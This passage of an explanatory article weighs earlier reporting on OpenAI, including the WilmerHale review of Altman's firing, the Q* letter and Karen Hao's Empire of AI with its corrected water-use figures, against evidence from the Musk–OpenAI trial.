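Reuters' sources claimed that the letter existed and that it influenced the directors. The trial did not test the first claim. The second looks doubtful, since three of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman gave other reasons under oath. They did not mention Q*, but that is not conclusive, because the lawyers had little reason to ask about it. Musk's first lawsuit, in February 2024, had suggested that Q* might amount to AGI, but the claims that reached the jury did not depend on that. The research was real and led to o1, the reasoning model OpenAI released in September 2024.

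### The WilmerHale review

The law firm WilmerHale's review also counts against the Q* explanation. OpenAI said in its March 2024 summary of the review that the firm had ruled out concerns about safety and the pace of development as reasons for Altman's firing. The value of this evidence depends on how accurately OpenAI summarized the lawyers' findings.

Farrow said in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that the directors who had fired Altman demanded the investigation as a condition of leaving. Taylor and Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, chose WilmerHale and oversaw its work, according to OpenAI (2023). OpenAI said the firm interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The firm looked at the complaints that had reached the old board and at other issues it identified.

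The trial revealed almost nothing more about the review's scope. Musk's lawyers had asked the judge to exclude the review, arguing among other things that OpenAI had disclosed privileged material selectively. Privilege lets a client keep its lawyers' advice confidential, and a company that reveals only the flattering parts of that advice can mislead a jury. Atkins (2026) reported in *Ketamine, WilmerHale Probe Off Limits In Musk-OpenAI Trial* that the judge largely agreed with Musk.

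OpenAI's summary of WilmerHale's review is best known for the finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but it is less favourable to him than that phrase suggests. The firm also found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", which means it was entitled to dismiss him, though not obliged to. WilmerHale concluded that the board's original announcement, which said Altman had not been consistently candid, "accurately recounted" its decision and reasons, which is evidence that the directors were sincere. The summary includes no finding on whether Altman had misled them.

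The trial did support WilmerHale's main criticism of the directors, that they acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. Toner's deposition covered the same failings. Lopatto reported that neither Altman nor Brockman had been able to give his side and that the board had not pulled their personnel files. Nadella was harsher, calling the board's handling of the dismissal "sort of amateur city" (Lopatto, 2026).

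Farrow said that he and Marantz had confirmed there was no written report. WilmerHale gave its findings in oral briefings, and the public got only a press release of about 800 words. Farrow contrasted this with the firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which produced hundreds of published pages. The pretrial order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California is consistent with his account. It lists five exhibits about the review, none of which is a WilmerHale report: board resolutions, the press release, two sets of emails about media coverage and a social media post by Murati. The order is only weak support, because OpenAI could have withheld a privileged report from the other side.

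Zilis testified that her greatest concern about the aftermath of the dismissal was that WilmerHale had not told the public what really happened. She had left the board months before the dismissal, so she had not seen the process from inside. Her complaint also applies more to OpenAI than to WilmerHale, since a law firm's client normally decides what to publish.

The reported testimony doesn't settle who heard the findings. Altman told Farrow he believed that everyone who joined the board later had received the briefing. One of The New Yorker's sources, who had direct knowledge, called this a lie, though Farrow allowed that Altman might have been misinformed. The testimony also leaves open Farrow's account of a director who apparently wanted to vote against OpenAI's for-profit conversion but appears in the minutes as abstaining, after a lawyer warned that a vote against could attract too much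 scrutiny. OpenAI disputes that account. Farrow pointed out that once OpenAI is a listed company, Delaware law could let shareholders demand documents behind the WilmerHale review.

### The parts of *Empire of AI* outside the case

The Oakland trial did not test Hao's main argument, that AI companies resemble empires. According to Drilled, a climate news outlet, she thinks they extract labour, energy, minerals, land and water. Her examples include Kenyan workers who sorted violent and sexual text for OpenAI, and residents of Cerrillos, near Santiago, who resisted a Google data centre. Workers' pay in Nairobi had no bearing on Musk's claims, so neither side had reason to investigate it.

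The case came closest to Hao's structural argument in the proposed testimony of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Musk's expert on AI safety. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Russell could tell jurors that companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks. Hao also thinks competition pushes AI companies to take too little care. But Russell's opinion did not cover the people whose labour and water the race uses, which is most of what Hao means by empire. Her comparison with empires is also an interpretation, which readers would have to judge for themselves even if a witness confirmed the facts behind it.

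Hao's picture of a near-religious belief in AGI has a little more support. The founders' 2017 emails about an AGI dictatorship show how seriously they took the idea, but not whether their belief was religious. OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft, also a trial exhibit, defines AGI in purely economic terms, as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", but the people who agreed to that definition could still have revered AGI. The story that Sutskever burned an effigy of AGI at a staff retreat remains untested, since the published accounts of his testimony do not mention it.

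### Claims that witnesses confirmed in passing

The press had reported on Altman's interest in running for governor of California since 2017. At trial, Molo asked why Altman had been so intent on becoming OpenAI's chief executive that year, and showed him the email in which Brockman and Sutskever asked how AGI related to his "political goals". Altman answered, "I was thinking about running for governor at the time," according to California Insider. The email was already public, but Altman's answer makes clear what his co-founders meant.

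His answer does not confirm the claim in Hagey's biography that he talked about running for president. According to Moneywise, Nathan Watters, a former boyfriend of Altman's, told Hagey that during the 2016 presidential election Altman said, "I'm gonna run. I think I can win." Altman disputes this and says he was not seriously considering a campaign. His admitted interest in another office makes an interest in the presidency somewhat more believable, but Watters's recollection is still uncorroborated.

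Toner confirmed another report, published within days of Altman's dismissal, that the board had approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic. In her deposition, she said the merger was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Sutskever had remembered her as the director most in favour. Her own account suggests less enthusiasm than he remembered, but it supports the reports that the board took the idea seriously.

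Zilis's testimony was more useful because it added a witness. She was on the board when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and she said the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" that nobody had told them beforehand. It was the first concern about Altman that she raised internally. Toner's account of the same complaint had been public since 2024. The two are unlikely to have coordinated their accounts, since Toner voted to dismiss Altman, while Zilis did not and texted him her support after his removal. Zilis's ties to Musk are a reason for some caution.

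### Errors and corrections

Of the earlier accounts, Semafor's 2023 article on Musk's departure has the clearest factual errors, in its dates and its figure for his donations. Altman's testimony gives some support to its claim that OpenAI was short of money in 2018. According to Lopatto and Field (2026), he said the suspension of Musk's donations in 2017 had left OpenAI with "an extremely short runway of cash", and that in 2018 it raised just under $50 million against a goal of $100 million. Altman had an interest in stressing the harm Musk had done, and Brockman sounds much less worried in his notes from November 2017. But missing a fundraising goal by half is a real problem, so Semafor was right to report that OpenAI had trouble with funding.

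The most serious known error in Hao's book is unrelated to the trial. *Empire of AI* said that Google's proposed data centre in Cerrillos could need more than 1,000 times as much water as the town's population. Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, questioned the figure, and Hao acknowledged the mistake in November 2025, according to WIRED (2025). In a post the next month, Hao (2025) explained that a Chilean government document had labelled cubic metres as litres. A cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so the document understated the town's water use by a factor of 1,000.

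The corrected figures are almost equal. Under Google's environmental report, the data centre could use up to 169 litres of water a second, or about 5.33 billion litres a year. Cerrillos's roughly 88,000 residents used about 5.10 billion litres in 2019. The new text therefore reads that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population".

Masley still disagrees. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, he puts the data centre's use at about 0.22 times the city's, which would make the original claim wrong by a factor of about 4,500. Much of the remaining gap depends on whether to count the most water Google could draw or the smaller amount it would probably use. Hao chose the maximum because she found no scientific consensus on how far to reduce it, and because companies can later ask for more, citing Amazon's request for 48% more water at its data centres in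 Aragon, Spain. "Could use" accurately describes that maximum, but it is not a forecast.

Hao's second correction concerned AI's worldwide water use. She had written in the book that AI could "consume" 1.1 trillion to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The researchers she cited had estimated withdrawals, a larger quantity that includes water later returned to its source. Hao changed the verb and added that the water was mostly fresh.

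Some critics have since made the first mistake sound broader than it was. The introduction to a July podcast, Bateman and Masley (2026), says a bestselling book "overestimated AI's water use by one thousand times". The thousandfold error affected only the book's comparison with one town, not its estimate of AI's overall water use. It was still a bad error, and Hao accepted that a common-sense check would have caught it. The figure she relied on implied that each resident used about 0.16 litres of water a day, less than a glassful.

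Masley caught the error by checking a part of the book that the lawyers in Oakland had no reason to read. An account that came through the trial without a correction may still contain mistakes, because lawyers rarely care whether a journalist got a date or a quotation wrong. The hearsay ruling also meant nobody took witnesses through Hagey's article line by line in front of the jury. Even when testimony does expose a mistake, an editor may not go back and fix a story from 2023.
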